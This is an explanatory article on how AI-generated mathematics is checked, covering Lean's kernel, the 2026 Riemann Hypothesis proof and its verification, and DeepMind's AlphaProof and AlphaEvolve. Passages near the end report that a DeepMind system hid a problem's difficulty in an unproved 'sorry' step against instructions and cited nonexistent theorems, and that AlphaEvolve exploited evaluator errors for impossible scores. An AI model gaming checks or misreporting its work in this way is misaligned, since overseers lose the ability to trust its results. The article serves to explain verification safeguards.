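# Checkable results from AI in mathematics and physics, and how far they generalise

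## What makes an AI-generated result checkable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce mathematical proofs, derivations in physics and predictions about molecules, often faster than people can read them. How far anyone can rely on such a result depends largely on whether it can be checked dependably. Mathematics has the strictest checks. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had run it through checking software and certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

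Nobody can certify an essay on economic policy in that way. Suppose the essay argues that a government should cut its tax on company profits because an earlier cut raised investment. A reader can look up the investment figures and redo the sums. It is harder to settle whether the earlier cut caused the rise, because nobody observed what firms would have done without it. The recommendation also depends on how one group's gain is weighed against another's loss, and two careful economists can disagree about that even if they agree on every figure. Even the easier checks are slow, and the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

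A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The continuations it produces are likely, but they can be false. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A formal language is a notation with rules so exact that a program can decide, without judgement, whether a piece of writing obeys them. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step. Most AI-generated formal proofs use a proof assistant called Lean.

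### Checkers and their errors

A checker, or verifier, is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result. It may be a program, a simulation, an experiment, a comparison with a withheld answer, or an expert's review of a manuscript.

A checker can make two kinds of error, passing a wrong result or rejecting a right one. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong results that a checker accepts. If a referee receives 200 wrong proofs and accepts 10, her false-pass rate is 5%. This rate alone does not determine what share of her accepted proofs are wrong, which also depends on how many sound proofs she received.

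Making a checker less likely to pass wrong results tends to make it reject more correct ones. A checker that rejects everything has a false-pass rate of zero but is useless. Lean is very strict and rejects a proof that skips a step any human reader would grant. A rejection therefore means only that the submitted text does not establish the theorem. The theorem may well be true, and the idea behind the proof may be sound. The strictness is worthwhile because a false pass does more lasting damage than a false rejection. An author can repair a rejected proof and resubmit it, but once a wrong result has passed, other people start building on it.

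A proof checker can provide an independent test of an AI model's proof because the two have little in common beyond running on computers. An article in the Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, contrasts the model's statistical guesswork with the checker's complete literalness. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe the arrangement as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". The part of Lean that has to be correct is about 8,000 lines long. The system that searches for the proof can be large, obscure and unreliable, because its mistakes waste time but do not make the checker's verdict wrong.

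### The gap between finding and checking

The finding-checking gap is the difference between what it costs to find a result and what it costs to check one. Take the number 8,051, and ask for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product it is. The plain method is to try divisors in turn. Nobody need go beyond the square root of 8,051, which is about 89.7, because in any pair of factors the smaller one lies below that. Trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) brings 22 failures before 83 divides exactly and leaves 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication:

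83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

The number theorist Carl Pomerance was asked to factor 8,051 in a contest, and spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut before he fell back on trial division. He could have noticed that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The effort needed to find the factors depends on the finder's method and luck, but checking them takes one multiplication however they were found. This is why a checker can accept a result from an AI system that nobody understands. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a similar case from differential equations, where courses often teach solution techniques without justifying them. The missing justification hardly matters, because a student can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

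The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly with size. For a 30-digit number made of two 15-digit primes, trial division could mean working through candidates up to about 10¹⁵, while checking the answer by multiplying on paper takes 225 single-digit products. Faster methods than trial division exist, but they also become impractical for large enough numbers. Cook notes that recovering the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes is practically impossible, while checking them takes a split second, and that the security of the internet depends on this difference. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives an everyday example. A party guest who is told he knows the woman in the corner can confirm it at a glance, but without the hint he would have to search the whole room for someone he knows. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether a computer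 can also quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly verify.

For many tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. For other tasks, checking takes much longer. Anyone can propose in a few seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet does them good. Language models make this imbalance worse because they speed up proposing ideas but not testing them. Monperrus, a software researcher, complains that AI can now generate a full scientific paper in minutes, while each submission takes reviewers hours.

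An answer key prepared in advance makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems whose statement is enough to check an answer from problems that someone can check only with privileged information, such as a key. The factoring problem is of the first kind, because multiplying the factors confirms them even if nobody has ever seen them before. A key exists only where somebody has already solved the problem, so comparing an answer with it tests the solver but adds nothing to what people know about the problem.

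### How checks differ

A check's speed and noise matter, as do the resources it uses and its false-pass rate. Speed is the time until a verdict arrives, and noise is how much the verdict varies when someone repeats the check. Two other properties are easier to overlook: how much of the claim the check covers, and whether it tests what people actually want.

The factoring example shows both. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that they are factors of 8,051. It does not prove that 8,051 has no others. Proving that also requires showing that 83 and 97 are prime, which takes a few more short divisions. A checker that only multiplies will also accept 1 × 8,051, which is correct but useless to the person who asked, so the question above specified factors larger than 1.

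Wei gives a similar list with AI training in mind: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, checking many solutions at once, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions by quality. By low noise he means that the verdict closely matches the solution's quality. This definition combines inconsistency and inaccuracy, which are better treated separately because a check can give the same wrong verdict every time.

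The table compares six common kinds of check. A numerical certificate, in the second row, is a short piece of data that lets anyone confirm a computed answer without repeating the computation. The factors of 8,051 are one example. Cook lists others that show that a large number is prime, that the solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible, or that a problem has no solution.

| Kind of check | False passes | Cost and speed | Noise | Share of the claim covered | How it can miss the thing wanted |
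|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Very rare; they need a fault in the checking software | Seconds to hours of computing, once someone has written the proof formally | None | All of the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Numerical certificate | Very rare with exact arithmetic; rounding can let errors in | Usually seconds or minutes | None with exact arithmetic | One number or one problem at a time | The problem as posed leaves out a condition |
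| Simulation | Depend on how well the model matches the real system | Seconds to months of computing | Low; random inputs add some | The conditions simulated | The result exploits a flaw in the model |
| Physical experiment | Depend on the statistical threshold, the design and the apparatus | Hours to years; often expensive | Moderate to high; repetition lowers it | The samples and conditions tested | The quantity measured is a stand-in for the one of interest |
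| Blind assessment against withheld answers | Low for a large test set, if the answers stay secret | Cheap per prediction; the answers may have cost years | Depends on errors in the answers | The test cases, and by inference similar ones | Later cases differ from the test cases |
| Expert judgement | Vary with the expert and the length of the work; seldom measured | Hours to years | High; experts disagree | Potentially everything | Fluent writing sways the reader |

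Freer and Subramanian use the term "specification risk" for the hazard in the last column of the first row. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement matches what the author meant.

A check with little noise can still be a bad one. If a simulation's equations leave out friction, for example, a thousand runs will agree with each other and all be wrong about a real machine. Experiments test the real system, but their results are noisy. Suppose an experimenter announces an effect whenever there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce data at least as extreme. Even with faultless apparatus, he will announce about one in twenty of the non-existent effects he tests.

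Unlike the other methods, blind assessment measures the reliability of a system. If a system predicts 90 of 100 withheld answers correctly, a user can expect it to be right about nine times in ten on similar cases, but still does not know which answers are right. A formal proof or a certificate verifies a single result, regardless of the record of the system that produced it.

Expert judgement is the slowest check on the list, and among the hardest to measure. After four years' work on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were "99%" sure of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The same article reports that one independent checking program got through the far longer Riemann proof in 28 minutes. That time leaves out the work of putting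 the proof into formal language, which has to be done before any program can check it. For the Kepler proof, this took about 20 years of human labour, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026. AI systems now do much of this translation, so it takes less human labour than it did. Expert judgement is also the only check on the list that can consider whether the result was worth having.

### Correct, new and important

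Saying "AI has solved a problem" usually means claiming that the result is correct, that it is new, and that it matters. These claims need separate checks, and the strict checkers test only for correctness. For example, a carefully computed sum of two random 900-digit numbers is correct and almost certainly new, but it doesn't matter to anyone.

Novelty is hard to check because one earlier paper with the same theorem refutes it, but no search of the literature can quite prove it. Cook raises the same difficulty about showing that a problem has no solution, asking "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" Lean doesn't help, because it accepts a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem no matter how many times the theorem has been proved before. When Claude produced a result related to the Riemann Hypothesis in August 2026, Anthropic checked novelty and correctness separately. Two of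 its mathematicians examined how the work related to earlier research, relying on what they knew and could find, while another member of staff worked with Claude on a Lean version, which the program checked for correctness.

Programs are even less able to judge whether a result is important. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that a journal judges whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean does not address the second question. Lean will certify even a statement as uninteresting as 17 plus 18 equals 35. A problem's fame is not a reliable guide to the importance of solving it either. In a lecture reported by The Indian Express, Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that failed attempts and partial progress can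 teach mathematicians more than the solution itself.

On that view, a proof can be correct, new and long sought, and still deliver less than people hoped. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics similarly complained that the announcement put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It also denied that any mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The second objection is weaker, because a few hours after the association published it, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Formal checking does not address the complaint about understanding. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" to see the problem solved but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to the International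 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

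## How does a computer check a mathematical proof?

A proof assistant treats a proof as a computer program and checks that the program has the right type. In programming, every piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and every function declares which types it takes and returns. If a function declares that it returns a number but returns text, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, reports an error before the program runs. The proof assistant Lean applies the same kind of check to mathematics, using types that can express theorems.

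### Statements as types, proofs as programs

In the Curry–Howard correspondence, named after Haskell Curry and William Howard, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So a program that takes a pair and returns it in reverse order proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P".

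Statements about numbers work in a similar way. A proof that every number has a given property is a function that takes any number n and returns a proof that n has the property. A proof that at least one number has the property is a pair consisting of such a number and a proof that it has the property. A false statement such as 0 = 1 is a type that no program has.

A function that does nothing except call itself never finishes and could have any return type, so it would count as a proof of any statement, like a circular argument. Lean therefore accepts a function in a proof only after establishing that the function always finishes.

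As Xataka explains, Lean divides the work between two layers. The elaborator, a large layer, translates what a person or an AI system writes, including abbreviations, into a program in a very plain language. The kernel, the small part that has to be correct, then checks that program step by step. Its central rule is that if f turns proofs of P into proofs of Q, and x is a proof of P, then f applied to x is a proof of Q. If x proves anything else, the kernel rejects the step. Once the kernel has worked out the type of the whole program, it compares that type with the statement of the theorem. This can involve arithmetic. For 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel calculates the left-hand side and finds the same number on the right.

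Most people who write Lean proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions in May 2025. A new proof can use any of them. The kernel has already checked the theorems, so an author can cite one by name without proving it again.

### The sum of two even numbers

Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
import Mathlib

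theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The statement runs from the word "theorem" to the sign ":=". It takes two natural numbers, m and n, a proof hm that m is even, and a proof hn that n is even. The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes after the colon. Everything after "by" is the proof.

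Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some number r. A proof that m is even is therefore a pair, which the first "obtain" line splits into a number a and the equation m = a + a. The next line does the same for n, giving b and n = b + b. The last line proves that m + n is even by building a new pair from the number a + b and a proof, found by "omega", that m + n equals (a + b) + (a + b). For example, if m is 6 and n is 10, then a is 3, b is 5, and a + b is 8, so the equation is 16 = 8 + 8.

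"Omega" is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof automatically. It handles simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers. If someone changed a + b to a in the last line, omega would have to prove that m + n = a + a, which is false unless n is 0, so Lean would report an error. A bug in omega cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever omega produces, just as it checks what an AI system writes.

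### Axioms, placeholders and shortcuts

Every proof rests on unproved assumptions. Lean adds three standard axioms to its basic rules. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat different objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The axiom of choice selects an element from any non-empty collection, even if nobody can say how to find one. Lean also uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false. Most mathematicians use all of these principles without comment.

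An author can add further axioms, including the statement to be proved. Two lines are enough to declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing the axiom, and the file will compile. Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of any missing proof, so that people can sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later. The American Institute of Mathematics has a file of open problems in number theory written this way. One entry states that the Euler–Mascheroni constant, a number close to 0.577, is irrational, with "sorry" where the proof would go. Lean prints a warning that the declaration uses "sorry", which can be seen on the problems in the formalisation leaderboard on Lean's website, but it does not treat the gap as an error.

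Another shortcut speeds up long calculations. The tactic "decide" makes the kernel do a calculation itself, which can be slow. The tactic "native_decide" instead uses Lean's compiler to turn the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This is much faster, but the proof then depends on the compiler being correct, and the compiler is a far larger piece of software than the kernel.

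The command "#print axioms", followed by the name of a theorem, exposes all of these shortcuts. It lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A "sorry" anywhere in those dependencies appears in the list, as does an invented axiom or a use of native_decide. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof uses none of the shortcuts.

### When Lean itself is wrong

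If a bug in a proof checker's kernel lets it accept a proof of 0 = 1, the kernel can be made to accept anything, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Such bugs matter more when AI systems search for proofs, because a system that makes millions of attempts may find one that a mathematician working in good faith would never encounter.

Lean's kernel has sometimes been wrong, as Xataka notes. The clearest recent failure came in 2026, when a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was announced as verified in Lean. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 3, for example, the sequence runs 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The disproof relied on a bug in Lean, and once the developers fixed the bug, the proof was invalid. In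 the same year, people using AI bug-finding tools found several other loopholes in Lean, which the developers also closed.

The main defence against a kernel bug is to check the same proof with several kernels. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as the Hindustan Times points out. If each of two kernels had one chance in a thousand of passing a particular wrong proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance of both passing it would be one in a million. But the faults may be related, because two programmers can misread a rule in the same way. And if the rule itself is unsound, even a perfect implementation will be unsound.

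### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

All of these precautions came into use in November 2026. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number s (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers, and Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given limit can differ from the standard estimate.

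Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the proof, posted a four-page note and a Lean library on his personal website on 20 November. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he and Claude had worked on the problem in earnest since 6 October. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that on the same day OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. Alpöge and Claude found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November and had a proof of a more general hypothesis the next day.

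The argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which mathematicians detect by differentiating. Whole numbers have no useful equivalent of differentiation. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the note's description of a substitute, a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that carry one kind of highly symmetric function to another. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a count up to a million would need about a thousand links.

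The note could not have persuaded anyone on its own, so the case depended on the code and on people outside Anthropic checking it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Anthropic had also made its stock market debut the day before, and he called the timing "horrible".

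The release contained 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, spread over 14 compressed archives. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used his questions as their criteria.

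*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. In words, the definition is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, s is not a negative even number, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it one.

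Dozens of people compiled the library without errors. Each run also exported the full proof as a plain file in the kernel's own language, and everyone obtained the same file, according to the joint statement reprinted in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), kept a public log of the most extensive checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched the export byte for byte, over more than 61.5 billion bytes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

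The export also helps guard against tampering. Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious author could in principle use one to interfere with Lean or falsify its output. The export contains only data, so a separate checker can read it without running any of Alpöge's code.

To check whether the theorem was the right one, the community wrote a new file that imported only Mathlib and stated only the hypothesis. Two independent tools, "comparator" and the comparison mode of a checker named con-leche, compared this statement with the one in Alpöge's library, and both found them identical. This rules out a trick in which an author redefines a word such as "zeta" somewhere in 17 million lines and proves an easier theorem under the famous name. Sutherland also found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains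 no "sorry" and no appeal to the compiler.

The table gives the results for each checker as they stood on 22 November. The times come from HeadTopics' account of Sutherland's log.

| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Comes with Lean | Accepted every file separately; Sutherland's run on the full export was unfinished |
| nanoda | Written independently, in the language Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
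| con-leche | Has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof | Accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of the same kind | Accepted the export, according to the joint statement |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean itself | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

Nanoda used 80 processor threads, so its half-hour run is equivalent to up to 37 hours on a single thread. The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export was still going a day later. Someone else may have finished such a run earlier. The gap is small in any case, because the official kernel had accepted each file and two independently written checkers had accepted the full export.

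The joint statement certified the statement and proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as correct and expressed "full confidence" in the result. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed it, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which launched in September 2025 according to the timeline on Lean's website. Neither organisation is part of Anthropic.

The verified theorems go beyond Riemann's original question to include the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes by their remainders. One of these functions separates primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 from those that leave remainder 3. *Гипотеза Римана* notes that the check covers every Dirichlet L-function but not the wider families for which mathematicians expect the same pattern. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released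 a formal proof of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

### What trust remains

Understanding AI says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is close to the truth, but the result also depends on the rules those programs implement and the definitions they take as given.

If Lean's rules were inconsistent, even a correct kernel could accept a proof of a false statement. The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron show that neither checker can accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. This condition is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. But a contradiction in set theory would undermine much of modern mathematics, so in this respect the Riemann proof is no less secure than the theorems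 in any textbook. Relying on these checkers also means trusting the software that checked the two soundness proofs and the compiler that turned con-leche into a working program.

A stray electrical fault can also change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory and turn a rejection into an acceptance. The same error is very unlikely to occur on dozens of machines, and the identical exports make this risk close to negligible.

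People have to judge whether the definitions are right. The comparison tools established that Alpöge proved Mathlib's statement, but they could not establish that this statement matches Riemann's. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. The project that Loeffler and Stoll describe provides indirect evidence too. It used the same library to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in regularly spaced sequences of numbers, which would be hard to do if the functions involved were defined badly wrong. Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove another statement already known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. The risk of a wrong definition is slight for a problem this famous, with a definition one line long, but greater for obscure theorems whose statements an AI system has translated itself.

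Sutherland put the chance of anything suspicious at "approximately zero". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", according to ENTER.CO.

### The Clay prize and a human draft

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Before it considers an award, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide. A certificate from Lean does not replace any of these requirements. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly", but he released no conventional proof with the code.

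A second claimed proof appeared a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked on the generalised hypothesis without AI for almost 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford University. He aimed to prove it for the Hecke L-functions, a wider family than Alpöge's that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months, and they expected to need about another year. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Alpöge's news changed their plan. Conrad feared that silence would strengthen a belief that human creativity now requires AI. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, on his blog and asked other mathematicians to examine it.

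Conrad found Masullo's approach credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he had not fully understood, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 Anthropic專家稱憑AI破解 史丹福學者另拋證明*. Conrad spoke before the Lean certification and conceded that the draft was still under heavy revision.

The draft's status is much less certain than that of the Lean proof. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. He gave no details and took no position on whether the overall strategy works. A proof assistant can't check the draft until someone translates it into a formal language. In late November mathematicians were still working through it and had neither accepted nor refuted the approach. The draft is also incomplete. On page 522 its author, Masullo, left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros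 lie.

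## How do AI systems use a checker to find new mathematics?

The Lean community checked the Riemann proof after it was finished. A checker can also help earlier, because a system can submit thousands of incomplete attempts and use the result of each check to choose the next one. Some AI systems use Lean this way during training and search. AlphaEvolve, a system built to find mathematical objects, uses a numerical score instead of a proof. Other systems reason in ordinary prose and use Lean only once they have an argument. The choice of method affects how much a result costs, which problems the system can solve and how easily people can read the answer.

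### Lean during training and search

AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by trial and error, using Lean to check whether each attempt succeeded. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the system in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in the journal Nature in November 2025, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

Learning by trial and error requires a very large number of problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical text into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. A mistranslated statement could still serve as practice, because Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement.

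AlphaProof first trained on human proofs from Mathlib. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that each example paired a stage in a proof with the tactic the human author used next. The system then trained on the translated statements by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever Lean accepted a proof.

AlphaProof looks for a proof by searching a tree. Each point in the tree is a list of what remains to be proved, and each branch is a tactic that changes the list. Some tactics split a goal into several. For example, a proof by induction needs both a first case and a step from each number to the next. The proof fails if either part fails, so AlphaProof works first on the part that looks harder.

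When a problem is difficult, AlphaProof also trains on that problem. It generates many variants, practises on them with Lean's check of each proof as the reward, and applies what it has learned to the original, as Particle News describes. A variant might add an assumption or restrict a claim about all numbers to even ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a nine-hour contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. A companion system, AlphaGeometry, solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that this took several days of computation.

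### DeepMind's search for open problems

AlphaProof's contest problems had known solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system for problems that nobody had solved. In this system, a general language model directs the search and can use AlphaProof as a tool. The model starts from a Lean file that has the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. It writes part of a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises until no "sorry" remains.

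Many of the test problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website. In Problem 125, set A contains the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and set B contains the numbers with the same property in base 4. The problem is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is.

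The sums leave gaps where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, as with 243 and 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, so no sum equals any number from 207 to 242.

In the run Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate, the model guessed that no fixed share exists and divided the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three in about ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model split that part into smaller claims: that suitable pairs of powers exist, that the sums leave gaps near them, and that these gaps drive the share towards zero. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved every remaining piece in under three minutes.

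The team ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection. It solved nine (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 it failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the nine statements cover only seven problems, because some are parts or variants of the same problem. They regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

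The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini, Google's language model, had translated the conjectures into Lean. To guard against mistranslation, the system first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence produced the right opening terms.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a much simpler agent on the nine Erdős statements that the full system had solved. This agent alternated between writing proofs and checking them with Lean. It solved all nine without AlphaProof or the full system's shared, ranked pool of earlier attempts. In a detailed comparison on six of the statements, the simple agent cost two to five times as much as the full system on two, including problem 125, and about half as much on the other four. The test left out the statements that the full system had failed to solve, so the simple agent might have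 solved some of those too.

AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did simple agents that used smaller language models. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the simple agent's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback. In a later experiment that supports this explanation, Adamczewski (2026, *OEIS Open*) gave newer models the same 492 conjectures and a few basic tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, at an average cost of $10 per success and with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The DeepMind team estimated its own average at roughly $10 too. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so the total is better evidence of what cheap, large-scale searching can do than of mathematical depth.

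The failed runs show why the final check has to cover the whole proof. The DeepMind system often moved a problem's entire difficulty into one helper statement, left it unproved by marking it "sorry", and proved everything else. It did this even when instructed not to. In other runs, it relied on supposedly established theorems that did not exist.

### A score in place of a proof

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing or the shortest route. AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, searches for such objects by improving computer programs. A person supplies an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the next round starts from the best of these.

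Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. One of these was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The number is six in the plane, because six coins fit exactly around a seventh. Nobody knows the number in 11 dimensions, but AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record of 592.

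To beat the record, AlphaEvolve had to place 593 spheres. It evolved search routines instead of writing down positions directly. Each routine started from the best arrangement found so far and had a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. This saves money because one expensive call to the language model can produce a routine that cheaply tries millions of arrangements.

The evaluator gave every sphere a radius of 1 and put the centre of each outer sphere at distance 2 from the origin, so that it touched the central sphere. It then measured the distance d between the centres in each of the 175,528 pairs of outer spheres. Two spheres overlap if d is less than 2, and each overlapping pair added a penalty of 2 − d. A total penalty of zero would mean the arrangement was valid. Rounding often keeps a computer from reaching exactly zero, but once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰,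 a short mathematical argument could show that an exact arrangement existed.

This check proves that 593 spheres fit, but it cannot prove that 594 do not. For example, seven coins of radius 1 spaced evenly around an eighth have a total penalty of about 1.85, so that arrangement fails, but infinitely many others remain, and scoring them one by one can never rule them all out. A general argument can. Seen from the centre, neighbouring coins must be at least 60° apart, and seven such gaps would need at least 420°, which is more than a full turn.

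In 11 dimensions, the best upper limit known at the time was 868 spheres, and AlphaEvolve did not lower it. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that AI agents sharing their solutions on a platform called EinsteinArena later raised AlphaEvolve's record to 604.

A score is also only as reliable as the evaluator. In an early experiment, AlphaEvolve produced highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration and received impossibly high scores. The team concluded that it should have restricted the candidates to simple step functions.

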